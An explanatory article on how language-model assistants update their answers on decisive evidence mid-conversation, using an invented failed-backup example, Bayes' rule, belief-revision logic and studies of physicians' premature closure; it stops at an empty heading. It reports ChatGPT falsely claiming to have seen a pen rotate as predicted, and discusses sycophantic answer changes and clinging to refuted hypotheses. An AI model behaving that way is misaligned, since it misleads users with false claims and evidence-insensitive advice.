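# How language models update on decisive evidence that arrives mid-conversation

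## What it means to fail to update in a conversation

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People often give an assistant a problem in pieces, leaving facts that the answer depends on out of the first message and supplying them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) call these conversations underspecified in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. An assistant that answers early then has to revise its answer when the facts arrive. This revision is usually called belief updating. It is easiest to judge when the new facts are decisive, meaning that they are so much more likely under one explanation than under its rivals that they should settle the question for practical purposes.

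In an invented example, a user tells an assistant that a nightly database backup job failed and asks why. The assistant answers that the job's password has probably expired, a common reason scheduled jobs fail, and advises the user to reset it. This is a fair guess given the information so far. The user then pastes a line from the job's log, "write failed: no space left on device," and adds that logging in by hand with the same password works. An expired password explains neither observation. A full disk explains the log line and would not prevent the login.

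The assistant might now reply: "An expired password is still the most likely cause. Reset it and run the job again. The disk message may be a side effect of the failed run."

It might instead reply: "The job stopped because the disk is full. Delete some old files and run it again. You could also check the password, in case it has expired."

Or it might reply, "The job stopped because the disk is full. Your login shows that the password works, so you don't need to change it. You can delete some old files and run the job again."

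Only the reply that drops the password explanation is a clean update, meaning that its answer, probability, wording and advice all change as much as the evidence warrants. For any plausible rates of each kind of job failure, the log line and the login together make the password very unlikely to be the cause.

### Two ways of keeping the old explanation

Both of the other replies under-update, meaning they shift less than the evidence warrants, but a single name for the fault would hide how they differ.

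In the reply that leads with the password, the assistant still puts its old hypothesis first. The user resets a password that worked and reruns the job, which fails again. The assistant mentions the new evidence, but only as a side effect of the problem it had already diagnosed. This failure closely resembles premature closure in medicine, where a physician stops considering reasonable alternatives after making a first diagnosis.

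Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes how a YouTuber known as FatherPhi asked ChatGPT what happens to a pen held level in both hands when one hand lets go. ChatGPT answered that the free end would swing down. He then let go with one hand on live video and held the pen level with the other. ChatGPT replied, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected." The magazine rules out a vision problem because the chatbots could name the pen's color and brand. That is thin support, since recognizing an object is easier than following its motion, and misperceiving evidence is a different fault from perceiving it and not using it.

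The reply that names the disk and then recommends checking the password has a subtler fault. It no longer favors the password hypothesis but still treats it as a live possibility. The recommendation is a leftover caveat, a qualification that presents a refuted hypothesis as still possible when its remaining probability and the stakes do not justify doing so. The user has already run that check and reported the result, so repeating it wastes a minute. A user who trusts the assistant may also conclude that the login was weaker evidence than it was. In other cases, the unnecessary check could be a scan or a replacement part, which would waste more time or money.

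The main reason to distinguish the two failures is that anyone who scores replies only by the cause they name will mark this one correct. Not every caveat is a leftover, however. Mentioning the password could have been sensible if the user had pasted the log line without saying anything about logging in, or had logged in under a different account from the job's.

### Changing an answer without good reason

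The opposite failure is over-updating, or changing an answer more than the evidence warrants. Suppose the user hadn't pasted a log or tried to log in, and had only written, "I don't think it's the password. Isn't it the disk?" An assistant that immediately declared the disk full would have changed its answer because of a hunch.

A model is sycophantic when it shifts toward a user's view because the user holds it, without evidence to support the shift. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) treat sycophancy as a useful process gone wrong. That process is "in-context updating", their term for any revision a model makes in light of new information in the conversation. It goes wrong when the model gives a user's bare assertion more weight than it deserves as evidence. On their account, whether a revision is warranted depends on the support available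 when the model answers, not on what turns out to be true. If the disk turned out to be full, the assistant that gave in to the hunch would have been right by luck. An assistant that followed a log line copied by mistake from another machine could be wrong and still have updated well.

The assistant in the example cannot inspect the disk, so the log line, the report of the login and the hunch would all reach it as text from the user. It therefore cannot follow a rule of discounting whatever users say. The log line is stronger evidence than the hunch because it would be strange if the disk had room, while a user could easily have the hunch whatever the cause.

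A model can also fail to update correctly after support withdrawal, in which the user retracts a premise without asserting its opposite. For example, the user might say at the start that company passwords expire every ninety days, and later write that this rule does not cover the job's account. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, describe the correct procedure as set subtraction: the model starts with the initial evidence, removes the withdrawn items, and works out what follows from the rest. If the remaining evidence includes a log line with the words "password expired", the original diagnosis of an expired password stands. If only the report of a failure remains, the diagnosis has lost much of its support. A model that drops its answer after every retraction will look responsive in the second case but will be wrong in the first. As Park and colleagues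 observe, neither repeating an answer nor abandoning it shows by itself that a model has reassessed anything.

### Where a belief shows

Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs, but it is convenient to speak of what an assistant "believes" about the failed job. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) offers a way to do this without settling the dispute. It treats a belief as an unobserved degree of belief between 0 and 1, inferred from many different outputs on the same case (stated probabilities, decisions, bets). The word is useful if that one number predicts the outputs reasonably well. In an ordinary reply about a failed job, the belief shows in four places.

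One thing that can fail to update is the answer, the cause that the reply names. It is the easiest to score but also the coarsest, since it stays the same whether the assistant thinks the disk is 51 percent or 99 percent likely to be the cause.

Another is the probability, which researchers obtain in two ways. They can ask the model how confident it is and take the number or phrase it gives, which *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) calls verbal confidence. Or they can read token probabilities. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so where the reply is about to name the cause, researchers can compare the probabilities of "password" and "disk". But these probabilities are for strings of text, not directly for hypotheses. "Disk", "storage" and "space" split the probability of a single explanation, and if the sentence so far is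 "the cause is the expired", then "password" will get a high probability almost regardless of the evidence.

A model's wording also expresses how strongly it believes something. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also from 2026, uses a prompt that matches ten phrases to ten probability ranges. For example, "unlikely" means 30 to 40 percent, "likely" means 60 to 70, and "almost certain" means 90 to 100. Ordinary prose is less precise, so a reader could take "It is also worth checking the password" to mean one chance in three or one in a thousand.

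The last part of updating is the action the assistant advises or, if it is an agent with access to the machine, takes. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a measure of how well an agent's actions fit its beliefs. They estimate what the agent believes about its situation and how much it values each outcome, find the best action given both, and calculate how much expected value the agent gives up by acting as it does. An agent that correctly identifies the full disk and then resets the password has a large gap.

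These four may not match for several reasons, some of which don't indicate a failure to update. Action depends on stakes as well as probability. A bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking, on average, at any probability above one in three. A model that puts the event at 60 percent and declines the bet looks inconsistent, though Smolin and Wilder allow that risk aversion could explain some such choices. They also point out that people turn vague beliefs into numbers imperfectly, and that the number depends on how the question is asked. A model may also close with a cautious line because such lines are common in technical advice.

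*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes putting the same case to a model in two separate conversations, asking for probabilities in one and an action in the other. If the stated probabilities capture the belief behind the action, someone who knows them should learn nothing more about the true outcome from seeing the action. Any extra information in the action is a sign that the model used something its stated probabilities left out.

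Smolin and Wilder distinguish a model, which is a fixed set of trained weights, from an instance, which is those weights together with the text of one conversation. The log line changes only the instance, so the belief in question is the instance's. If another user reports a failed job the next day, the same model may well bring up expired passwords, because the log line isn't in that conversation.

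### How the transcript feeds the next reply

A person who learns that the disk is full can stop thinking about the password, but a chat model has no stored opinion to replace. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* says that the service is stateless by default, so a developer sends the full conversation history with every request. OpenAI describes its text-generation requests the same way, and even when a developer uses its option to chain stored responses, it bills all the earlier tokens again as input. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that each reply becomes part of the input for the next one.

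When the assistant writes its second reply, it works from a document that contains the user's first question, its own statement that the password has probably expired, the log line and the report of the login. Only the text after the wrong diagnosis shows that it is obsolete. Developers can also write earlier assistant messages themselves, according to Anthropic's guide, so a researcher can plant a mistaken first answer and see how the model responds.

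Older dialogue systems for tasks such as booking kept an explicit "belief state", a record of what the customer currently wanted, and updated it before each action. A troubleshooting program built this way would have a field for the suspected cause and replace "expired password" with "full disk". *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) describes what a language model must do instead as append, select, deploy. It must add the new information to the old, select what now applies, and act on it. The model fails at selection if its reply still leads with the password, and at deployment if it identifies the disk as the cause but then tells the user to reset the password.

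Language models are usually causal transformers, in which later tokens cannot change the internal representations formed at earlier ones. Whatever the model computed at the words "expired password" is therefore still available when the log line arrives. Any correction has to happen at later tokens, as the model composes its new reply. The architecture allows this correction but does not guarantee it.

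Some services alter the record of a long conversation. Anthropic offers compaction, which replaces the early parts with a summary, and chat interfaces may drop the oldest messages as new ones come in. Either could remove the diagnosis, and a summary could also keep the conclusion but lose the reasons for it.

An early answer that remains in view may pull later answers toward it, an effect called anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) uses the term in its strict sense, in which even an arbitrary initial value shifts later estimates toward itself. Medical writers use it more loosely. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* describes clinical anchoring as undue influence from early information, such as a triage label or a colleague's first impression, which becomes the reference point for interpreting later information. The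 expired password is an anchor in this looser sense, because the guess was reasonable when the assistant made it. Anchoring is only one possible explanation for a reply that sticks with the password theory. A model that misread the log line could give the same reply, and so could a sycophantic model if the user had proposed the theory.

A model's opportunity to correct itself before it replies depends partly on its type. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers; OpenAI describes such models as producing internal reasoning tokens before the response. A reasoning model can therefore establish that a working login rules out an expired password before it writes any visible text. A model that answers directly may begin with "An expired password is still" and then have to continue that sentence. Mentioning an expired password in the reasoning is not a fault,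 since the model may raise the idea there and reject it. The reasoning is also an uncertain guide to what the model believes because, as Okcu and colleagues note, it need not reflect the computation that produces the answer.

The transcript can also retain the model's reasoning from earlier turns. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models receive this reasoning, while its earlier models do not. Anthropic keeps it for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, among others. When one of these newer models starts its second reply about the failed job, its input may include its whole earlier argument that an expired password caused the failure, as well as the conclusion.

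## What a good update looks like

Before anyone can say that an assistant moved too little, they have to work out how far it should have moved. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability of a hypothesis from its old probability and from how strongly it predicted the evidence. The rule is simplest with odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival:

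new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose that before the user pastes anything, the assistant assigns a probability of 80 percent to an expired password and 20 percent to a full disk, and considers no other cause. The odds are then 4 to 1 for the password. Suppose the log line and the successful login together have a probability of 0.002 if the password has expired and 0.8 if the disk is full, which is 400 times higher. Dividing 4 by 400 gives odds of 1 to 100, so the probability of an expired password falls from 80 percent to about 1 percent.

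Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives "half an update" a definite meaning. In base 10, odds of 4 to 1 are 0.6, and a ratio of 400 against the password subtracts 2.6, so the new log-odds are −2.0. An updater who moves only half of the 2.6 stops at −0.7, which is odds of 1 to 5, or about 17 percent. That is about seventeen times the probability that a full update gives.

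Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Suppose the log line has a probability of 0.04 if the password is the problem and 0.8 if the disk is full, while the successful login has a probability of 0.05 if the password is the problem and nearly 1 if the disk is full. Each is about 20 times likelier if the disk is full, so each adds about 1.3. An assistant that updated on the log line but not the login would also stop at 17 percent.

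The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* reviews several defenses of Bayesian updating. The best known is that a person who plans to update in some other way will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Some philosophers find this too practical a reason for a rule about belief, and argue instead that Bayesian updating makes beliefs more accurate.

### Doubting the source

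So far the assistant has assumed that the user's report is reliable. Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the report is uninformative, perhaps because the user copied it from notes about another machine, and that an uninformative report would look like this with probability 0.8 whatever the cause. If the password is the cause, the probability of the evidence becomes 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.8, or about 0.042, while it remains 0.8 if the disk is the cause. The likelihood ratio in favor of the disk drops from 400 to about 19, and the correct probability that the password is the cause is now about 17 percent.

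| What the assistant does | Effective likelihood ratio | Probability of the password |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the report and updates fully | 400 | 1% |
| Trusts the report and moves half the log-odds | 20 | 17% |
| Overlooks the login | 20 | 17% |
| Updates fully, with a 5% doubt about the report | 19 | 17% |

Someone who sees only the final probability cannot tell a flawed updater from a correct one with a slight doubt. Noor and Yang (2026) prove a general version of this in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*. They model a person who is told how a signal depends on the truth but only partly trusts that account, and gives the remaining weight to an alternative account. If the alternative is uninformative, so that each signal has the same probability whatever the truth, the person's belief never moves the wrong way or further than it would under full trust. An observer will see under-updating,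 even though the person applies Bayes' rule correctly.

Surprising evidence should also change how much the assistant trusts the report containing it. In the example, a sound report had only a 16 percent chance of containing this evidence, while an uninformative one had an 80 percent chance. The evidence should therefore raise the assistant's doubt about the report from 5 percent to about 21 percent. Noor and Yang give the example of a text message asking for money from a sibling who rarely texts, which may suggest a scammer more than a sibling in need. The rarity of the evidence matters even when the likelihood ratio stays the same. If a sound report were ten times less likely to contain the evidence under either cause, the ratio would still be 400, but an assistant with the same initial doubt should end up with a 58 percent probability that the password is the cause.

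A researcher who wants to measure under-updating therefore has to fix the reliability of the source. A second report from the same source can also help. Suppose that, if the source is sound, this report is independent of the first and equally strong evidence. An assistant that gives all evidence half weight will fall to 1 percent. An assistant that suspects the source is worthless will stay near 17 percent, since a worthless source would produce the second report as readily as the first.

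The same arithmetic applies to opinions. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) argue in *BASIL* that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence. If users suspect a full disk twice as often when the disk really is full as when it isn't, a hunch alone should lower the probability that the password is the problem from 80 percent to 67 percent. Ignoring the hunch would be a small mistake, much smaller than announcing that the disk is full.

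### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Sometimes nobody is sure what the evidence was. Suppose the user has closed the log, half remembers a line about disk space, and has not yet tried to log in. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, which averages over the possibilities:

new probability = q × (probability if the line was there) + (1 − q) × (probability if it was not)

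Here q is the assistant's new confidence that the line was there. With the earlier numbers, the password has a probability of 17 percent if the line was there and 95 percent if it wasn't. If q is 0.9, the password's overall probability is about 25 percent. If q is 1, Jeffrey's rule is the same as ordinary Bayesian updating.

The rule assumes that the experience changed only the assistant's confidence in the line, not what the line would imply. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey similarly says that ordinary updating is right only if the new evidence is fully believed and its relevance to everything else has not changed.

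Jonathan Weisberg argued that this makes both rules too rigid. In his example, a jelly bean looks red, so an observer becomes more confident that it is red. Learning later that the lighting is deceptive should reduce that confidence, even though the lighting had no bearing on the bean's color before the observer looked. An observer who applies Jeffrey's rule to only "red" and "not red" cannot make this correction. Wagner replies in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?* (2011) that Weisberg applied the rule to the wrong set of possibilities, and that a suitable set does allow such corrections. In the case of the failed job, an assistant should keep track of where the log came from as well as what it contained. If it remembers only "the disk is full", it cannot respond properly when it learns that the user opened the wrong log.

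None of these updates lowers the probability of the password explanation to zero, and none should. The statistician Dennis Lindley, in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, suggests that zero probabilities are "in a sense, unreasonable". Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence can change the mind of a person who starts there. Lindley wrote that people should leave a tiny probability for the moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise they would not change their minds even if astronauts brought some back. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that certainty is infinitely far away in log-odds, so no finite amount of evidence reaches it. Philosophers dispute the advice when there are infinitely many possibilities, such as every exact bias a coin might have, but that problem doesn't arise with a short list of causes for a failed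 backup.

"It could still be the password" remains true no matter what evidence arrives. The same could be said of countless causes that nobody would think to mention, so the mere possibility of a cause doesn't justify a caveat.

Bayes' rule also requires an assistant's current probability to equal the average of the probabilities it might hold after seeing the result of a check, weighted by how likely each one is. In the example, the assistant has a 16 percent chance of seeing both the log line and the successful login, which would lower the probability that the password is at fault to 1 percent. It has an 84 percent chance of missing at least one of them, which would raise that probability to about 95 percent. The weighted average is 80 percent, where the assistant began. An assistant that would stop blaming the password if it saw this evidence should therefore blame it more confidently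 if the evidence fails to appear. If its confidence would be the same either way, it is treating the check as uninformative.

This requirement has two limits. First, it depends on the updater's own estimate of what it will see, so an updater with misplaced distrust can meet it and still drift. If the reports are always sound, an assistant with the 5 percent doubt will average about 82 percent for the password over many such cases, although the right average is 80. Second, the requirement assumes that the updater remembers its evidence. Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger principle, Reflection, which says that people should defer to their own future beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample in which a diner eating spaghetti expects to have forgotten the meal a year later, but has no reason to doubt now that the meal is spaghetti. Similarly, an assistant has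 no reason to defer to the view it will hold once a chat service has dropped the log line from a long conversation.

### Taking back a reason

Logicians also study belief as all-or-nothing, and their work is especially useful when a user withdraws a statement. The dominant theory is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes its three operations on a set of beliefs. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing. Contraction removes a belief and enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision adds a belief and removes whatever contradicts it, which amounts to contracting by the belief's negation and then adding the belief.

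When the user reports that the password works, the assistant should replace "the password has expired" with "the password works", which is a revision. When the user only withdraws support, for example by taking back the ninety-day rule, the right update is a contraction, in which the assistant stops relying on the rule without concluding that passwords never expire. Park and colleagues point out that adding the negation of a premise while keeping the premise produces a contradiction.

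In AGM revision, the agent always accepts the new claim. This is more appropriate when the claim comes from a genuine log line than when it is someone's hunch. Logicians have therefore developed alternatives such as credibility-limited revision, in which an agent revises its beliefs only when it finds the new claim credible.

Under the AGM model, agents should also give up as little as possible. One of its postulates, Recovery, goes further by requiring that removing a belief and then restoring it brings back everything lost with it. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child. If a reliable source later confirms that she did have a child, the reader should believe that, but has no reason to believe again that she had a son and a daughter. Likewise, an assistant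 that regains one part of a discarded explanation should not restore the rest without a reason to believe it.

When an agent gives up a belief, which of its other beliefs it should also give up depends on why it held them. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob believes that Ms. Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. Likewise, two assistants that gave the same first diagnosis for different reasons could properly reach different conclusions after the same correction.

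Truth maintenance systems, which the computer scientist Jon Doyle developed in 1979, store the reasons for each belief. When the program drops an assumption, it withdraws only the beliefs that have no valid reason left. A chat model has only the transcript, so it has to reconstruct which conclusions depended on which assumptions.

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes two ways for new information to defeat an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the argument supports its conclusion, even though the conclusion may still be true. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist named Herbert says that not all swans are white, which rebuts the belief that they all are. Simon, who is reliable, then says that Herbert is incompetent, which undercuts Herbert's testimony. Herbert might still be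 right by accident, but his testimony is no longer a reason to reject the original argument that all swans are white, so that argument stands again.

In log-odds, a rebutting defeater adds weight to the other side, while an undercutting defeater removes weight already counted. Suppose the user has sent both the log line and the login report, then writes that the log came from another machine. The assistant should subtract the log line's 1.3 and keep the login report's 1.3. The probability that the password is the cause is then 17 percent, up from 1 percent before either report, and the disk remains the better explanation.

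The assistant can be confident that the disk is full only because the example allows just two causes. If a network fault were also possible, the login alone would still be evidence against a password problem, but it wouldn't show whether the disk or the network was at fault. The assistant could then no longer be confident that the disk was full, but it would still have no good reason to go back to blaming the password.

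### When a caveat is worth making

After a full update, the assistant still has to decide whether to mention the hypothesis it has rejected. A simple rule is to mention it only if its probability times the harm of missing it exceeds the harm of the distraction. Suppose overlooking an expired password would waste 20 minutes of the user's time, and an unnecessary check would take 1 minute. The assistant should then mention the password only if the probability that it has expired is above 1/20, or 5 percent. At 1 percent, leaving it out would waste 12 seconds on average, so the assistant should leave it out. At 17 percent, the omission would waste more than 3 minutes on average, so the caveat is worth making.

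An assistant with a 5 percent doubt about the report would therefore be right to ask which machine the log came from. That would help the user more than advice to check the password again, because it addresses the source of the doubt.

Higher stakes lower the threshold for mentioning a hypothesis. If missing it would waste 2,000 minutes, it would deserve a mention at any probability above 0.05 percent, and a 1 percent chance would be more than enough. But the estimate of time lost should include only what the mention would save. If the user clears the disk and reruns the job, a second failure will reveal the mistake within minutes, so leaving the hypothesis out might waste far less than 20 minutes. Each caveat also takes attention away from the others, and a reply that lists ten improbable causes makes the probable one harder to find.

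The rule's weakness is that it relies on judgments about how bad each outcome would be. A writer who wants to keep a caveat can always imagine a worse outcome from leaving it out. Anyone who uses the rule to grade replies should make those judgments before reading the replies.

### Objections to the standard

In real conversations, a single observation seldom settles a question, but Bayes' rule can combine several weak observations into decisive evidence. In the example, neither the log line nor the login alone lowers the probability of the password explanation below 17 percent, but together they lower it to 1 percent. The assistant has to check that the two are independent. If the user took both facts from the same outdated ticket, they could be wrong for the same reason, and giving each its full weight would count that ticket twice.

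Evidence can also rule out one hypothesis without establishing another. The message "no space left on device" can appear when a disk has free space but cannot register any more files. The assistant might then be wrong to recommend deleting a few large files, but would still be right to stop suspecting the password.

A harder objection is that nobody knows the likelihoods. The figure of 0.002 is invented, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes likelihoods as subjective opinions, except where known physical chances can replace them. But precise values matter less when the evidence is strong. With the prior at 80 percent, any likelihood ratio above 76 lowers the password's probability below the 5 percent threshold. Someone who put the ratio at 100 would give the password 4 percent, and someone who put it at 1,600 would give it 0.25 percent, but both would write the same reply.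 At a ratio of 1,600, so would someone who started out 95 percent sure of the password. In practice, evidence is decisive when reasonable disagreement about the numbers doesn't change what the assistant should say or do.

Doubt about the source is a bigger problem, because a chance of just over 1 percent that the report is uninformative is enough to put the password back above the threshold. When people disagree about whether an assistant under-updated, the cause may therefore be a small, unstated difference in how much they trust the source.

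Atwell and colleagues ask a model for its own prior and likelihoods, compute the probability that these imply, and compare it with the one the model states, so they don't need agreed numbers. This tests whether the model is consistent, but not whether it is right. A model that assigned the log line almost as high a probability under an expired password as under a full disk could pass while barely changing its stated probability. Later scores for language models build on these rules in several ways, and each has to specify where its likelihoods come from.

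It is sometimes reasonable to change one's mind without new evidence, although Bayes' rule seems to rule this out. In 1915 Einstein became more confident in general relativity without any new data, after working out that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. An assistant that rereads the first message and notices an implication it had missed may likewise have good reason to change its answer, even if the user has only asked "Are you sure?"

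### Criteria for a clean update

With the source's reliability and the relevant costs fixed in advance, an update on decisive evidence is clean if it meets these conditions:

- The probability of the old hypothesis falls by the full weight of the evidence, without reaching zero. A bare opinion moves it only as far as that opinion's likelihood ratio warrants.
- The assistant would have become more confident in the old hypothesis if the evidence had failed to appear.
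- The answer names the explanation that the evidence now favors, and the wording conveys about the right degree of confidence.
- The advice follows from the new probabilities and the stakes. It does not send the user to repeat a check whose result is already in the conversation, unless there is a specific reason to doubt that result.
- The reply presents the old hypothesis as a live possibility only if it passes the cost threshold. Explaining why the evidence rules it out is fine, and may save the user from wondering.
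- After a support withdrawal, the assistant keeps any conclusion that the remaining evidence still supports. In an example from Park and colleagues, a selector chooses a candidate who has priority, and then the priority is withdrawn. If that candidate also has the highest score, the choice should stay the same.

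## How physicians hold on to a first diagnosis

Physicians often have to act on a diagnosis before all the results are in, and researchers have studied for decades how well they revise it afterward. Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, discusses a 44-year-old man who went to a hospital with a headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, and a biopsy showed signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis, gave him steroids and a second drug, and sent him home when he improved. He continued to feel well, and the doctors kept the diagnosis even though repeated scans showed the masses getting worse. Four months after his first visit he came back disoriented and struggling with language, and a second biopsy revealed glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer.

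The man's improvement was weak evidence for vasculitis, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because steroids relieve the symptoms of many conditions, including brain tumors with swelling around them. The worsening scans were stronger evidence against it. Reviewers later noticed that the doctors had gradually come to treat the provisional diagnosis as certain, both in their thinking and in the chart, although no new result had confirmed it.

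### How often physicians stop too early

The doctors' error was premature closure, which *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) defines as "the failure to continue considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis was reached". The researchers collected 100 diagnostic errors involving internists (specialists in adult medicine) from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports. They read the records and, where they could, interviewed the people involved. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths.

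They judged seven of the errors to be nobody's fault. In the other 93 cases they counted 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Problems in the health system, such as poor communication, contributed to 65 percent of the errors, and problems in the physicians' thinking contributed to 74 percent. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and inadequate knowledge was uncommon. Voytovich and colleagues reported in 1985 that premature closure occurs at every level of training, which suggests that experience alone does not prevent it.

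A collection of diagnostic errors leaves out the cases where a physician stopped early and was right, so it can't show how often that happens. In *Predictive ability of an early diagnostic guess*, a study of primary care patients with chest pain, 51 percent of the guesses that doctors made in the first minutes matched the diagnosis a year later. Further investigation raised the figure above 80 percent.

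Simulations can capture cases in which a doctor stops considering alternatives early and is right, as well as those in which the doctor is wrong. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017) recorded 25 first-year doctors in 70 emergencies staged with a mannequin and actors. Two assessors scored the recordings and agreed that premature closure occurred in 79 percent of the sessions and anchoring in 76 percent. The doctors still reached the right diagnosis in 85 percent of the sessions, so most of those with premature closure must have ended correctly.

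In the same sessions, doctors who anchored took longer to reach the diagnosis and were more likely to settle on one too early (premature closure). The size of the delay is unclear, because the published estimate lies outside its own confidence interval. Some association between anchoring and premature closure was almost inevitable, because one of the two questionnaire items for premature closure was a tendency to anchor on a salient feature early in the diagnosis.

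### How a leading diagnosis changes the reading of evidence

Physicians might cling to a diagnosis because they ignore later findings, or because they interpret those findings as support. Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009), in *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, found signs of the second. They gave 84 family physicians a case of chest pain in which some findings suggested a heart problem, others suggested a muscle problem, and one was ambiguous. Physicians who diagnosed a pulled muscle played down important findings that others took as evidence of heart trouble. Most of the physicians said they were fairly or very certain of their diagnosis. But the result doesn't show whether they misread the findings because of their diagnosis or chose the diagnosis because of how they read the findings.

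A later experiment separated the two by choosing the leading diagnosis for the physicians. Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, gave 102 physicians three written cases, each with two competing diagnoses. One patient's fatigue, for example, could have come from diabetes or depression. Each case opened with information, called the steer, that favored one diagnosis. Neutral findings followed, and after each one the physicians rated which diagnosis it supported and updated their overall view. A control group of 36 physicians rated the same findings in random order, outside the cases, so they could not form a leading diagnosis.

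The physicians who had a leading diagnosis rated the findings as more favorable to it than the control group did. The more strongly they believed the diagnosis, the more they distorted the findings. Those with over ten years in practice distorted them by an average of 1.04 points on a 21-point scale, compared with 1.78 for the others.

This error differs from giving evidence too little weight. A neutral finding has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged. These physicians treated it as favoring the leading diagnosis, so they could become more confident without evidence, even if they combined their ratings correctly. Over many findings, this would produce entrenchment, in which later changes of belief tend to reinforce the first one.

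In the third case, the physicians also saw findings against the diagnosis the researchers had steered them toward. Kostopoulou and colleagues report that 56 percent of those who had at first leaned toward that diagnosis stayed with it, and that those who distorted more were more likely to stay. The researchers had used the same opposing findings to steer other physicians toward the rival diagnosis, so everyone ended up with the same, roughly balanced information. If order had made no difference, about half of the physicians would still have favored their initial diagnosis. The distortion of neutral findings is therefore better evidence of a bias than the share who stayed.

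When other physicians later worked through the same cases with a separate rating scale for each diagnosis, only about a third ended up favoring the first one. The scales may be part of the reason. In *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2016), 50 family physicians thought aloud as they rated findings. Half used a single scale that ran from one diagnosis to the other, and half used a separate scale for each. The two groups were equally likely to talk up the leading diagnosis, but differed in how much they talked down the weaker one. Asking physicians about both diagnoses may therefore change how they judge the weaker one.

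### Anchoring in emergency departments

Studies of written cases don't show whether the same thing happens with real patients. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) examined records of 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit, and in 4.1 percent of visits that reason mentioned heart failure.

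After adjusting for differences between the patients, Ly and colleagues estimated that doctors tested for a clot in 8.8 percent of the visits where the note mentioned heart failure and in 13.4 percent of the others. When doctors did test for a clot, they did so 15.5 minutes later on average if the note mentioned heart failure. They were also more likely to order a blood test for heart failure after such a note.

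Testing less could have been reasonable if the note meant that heart failure was the more likely cause that day. Ly and colleagues therefore counted the clots that doctors diagnosed within 30 days of the visit, and found nearly the same rate with the note (1.2 percent) as without it (1.1 percent). But in the emergency department, doctors diagnosed a clot in only 0.08 percent of visits with the note, compared with 0.23 percent of visits without it. Ly and colleagues conclude that the note delayed some diagnoses. Their conclusion assumes that a missed clot keeps causing symptoms until a doctor finds it.

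The comparison is observational. Patients with the note had more severe heart failure and fewer known risk factors for clots, and the adjustment may have missed other differences. The data are also consistent with a clot rate about a fifth lower in patients with the note, although doctors tested them about a third less often. Patients may also have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart failure was getting worse again, in which case the doctors may have anchored on the patient's account rather than the note. Either way, the comparison is evidence that early information affects which tests doctors order, but it doesn't show what doctors do after a test contradicts their diagnosis.

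In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe premature closure directly by timing how long people read. They gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some of which contained a striking but misleading detail. In a case of liver cirrhosis, for example, it was an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. When the misleading detail came at the beginning, the average accuracy score fell from 0.27 to 0.11. The students also spent 11 percent less time per word on the case, as one would expect if they had made up their minds early.

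But the detail was nearly as misleading at the end of a case, when there was little left to read. Accuracy was 0.17, the students named the disease the detail suggested almost as often, and their reading time was not reliably shorter. A misleading detail can evidently cause an error without making anyone stop early. Al Essa and colleagues also concede that students who read only to confirm a first idea might read faster. The researchers told the students to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct, which may have increased the effect.

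### Conservatism and corrected misinformation

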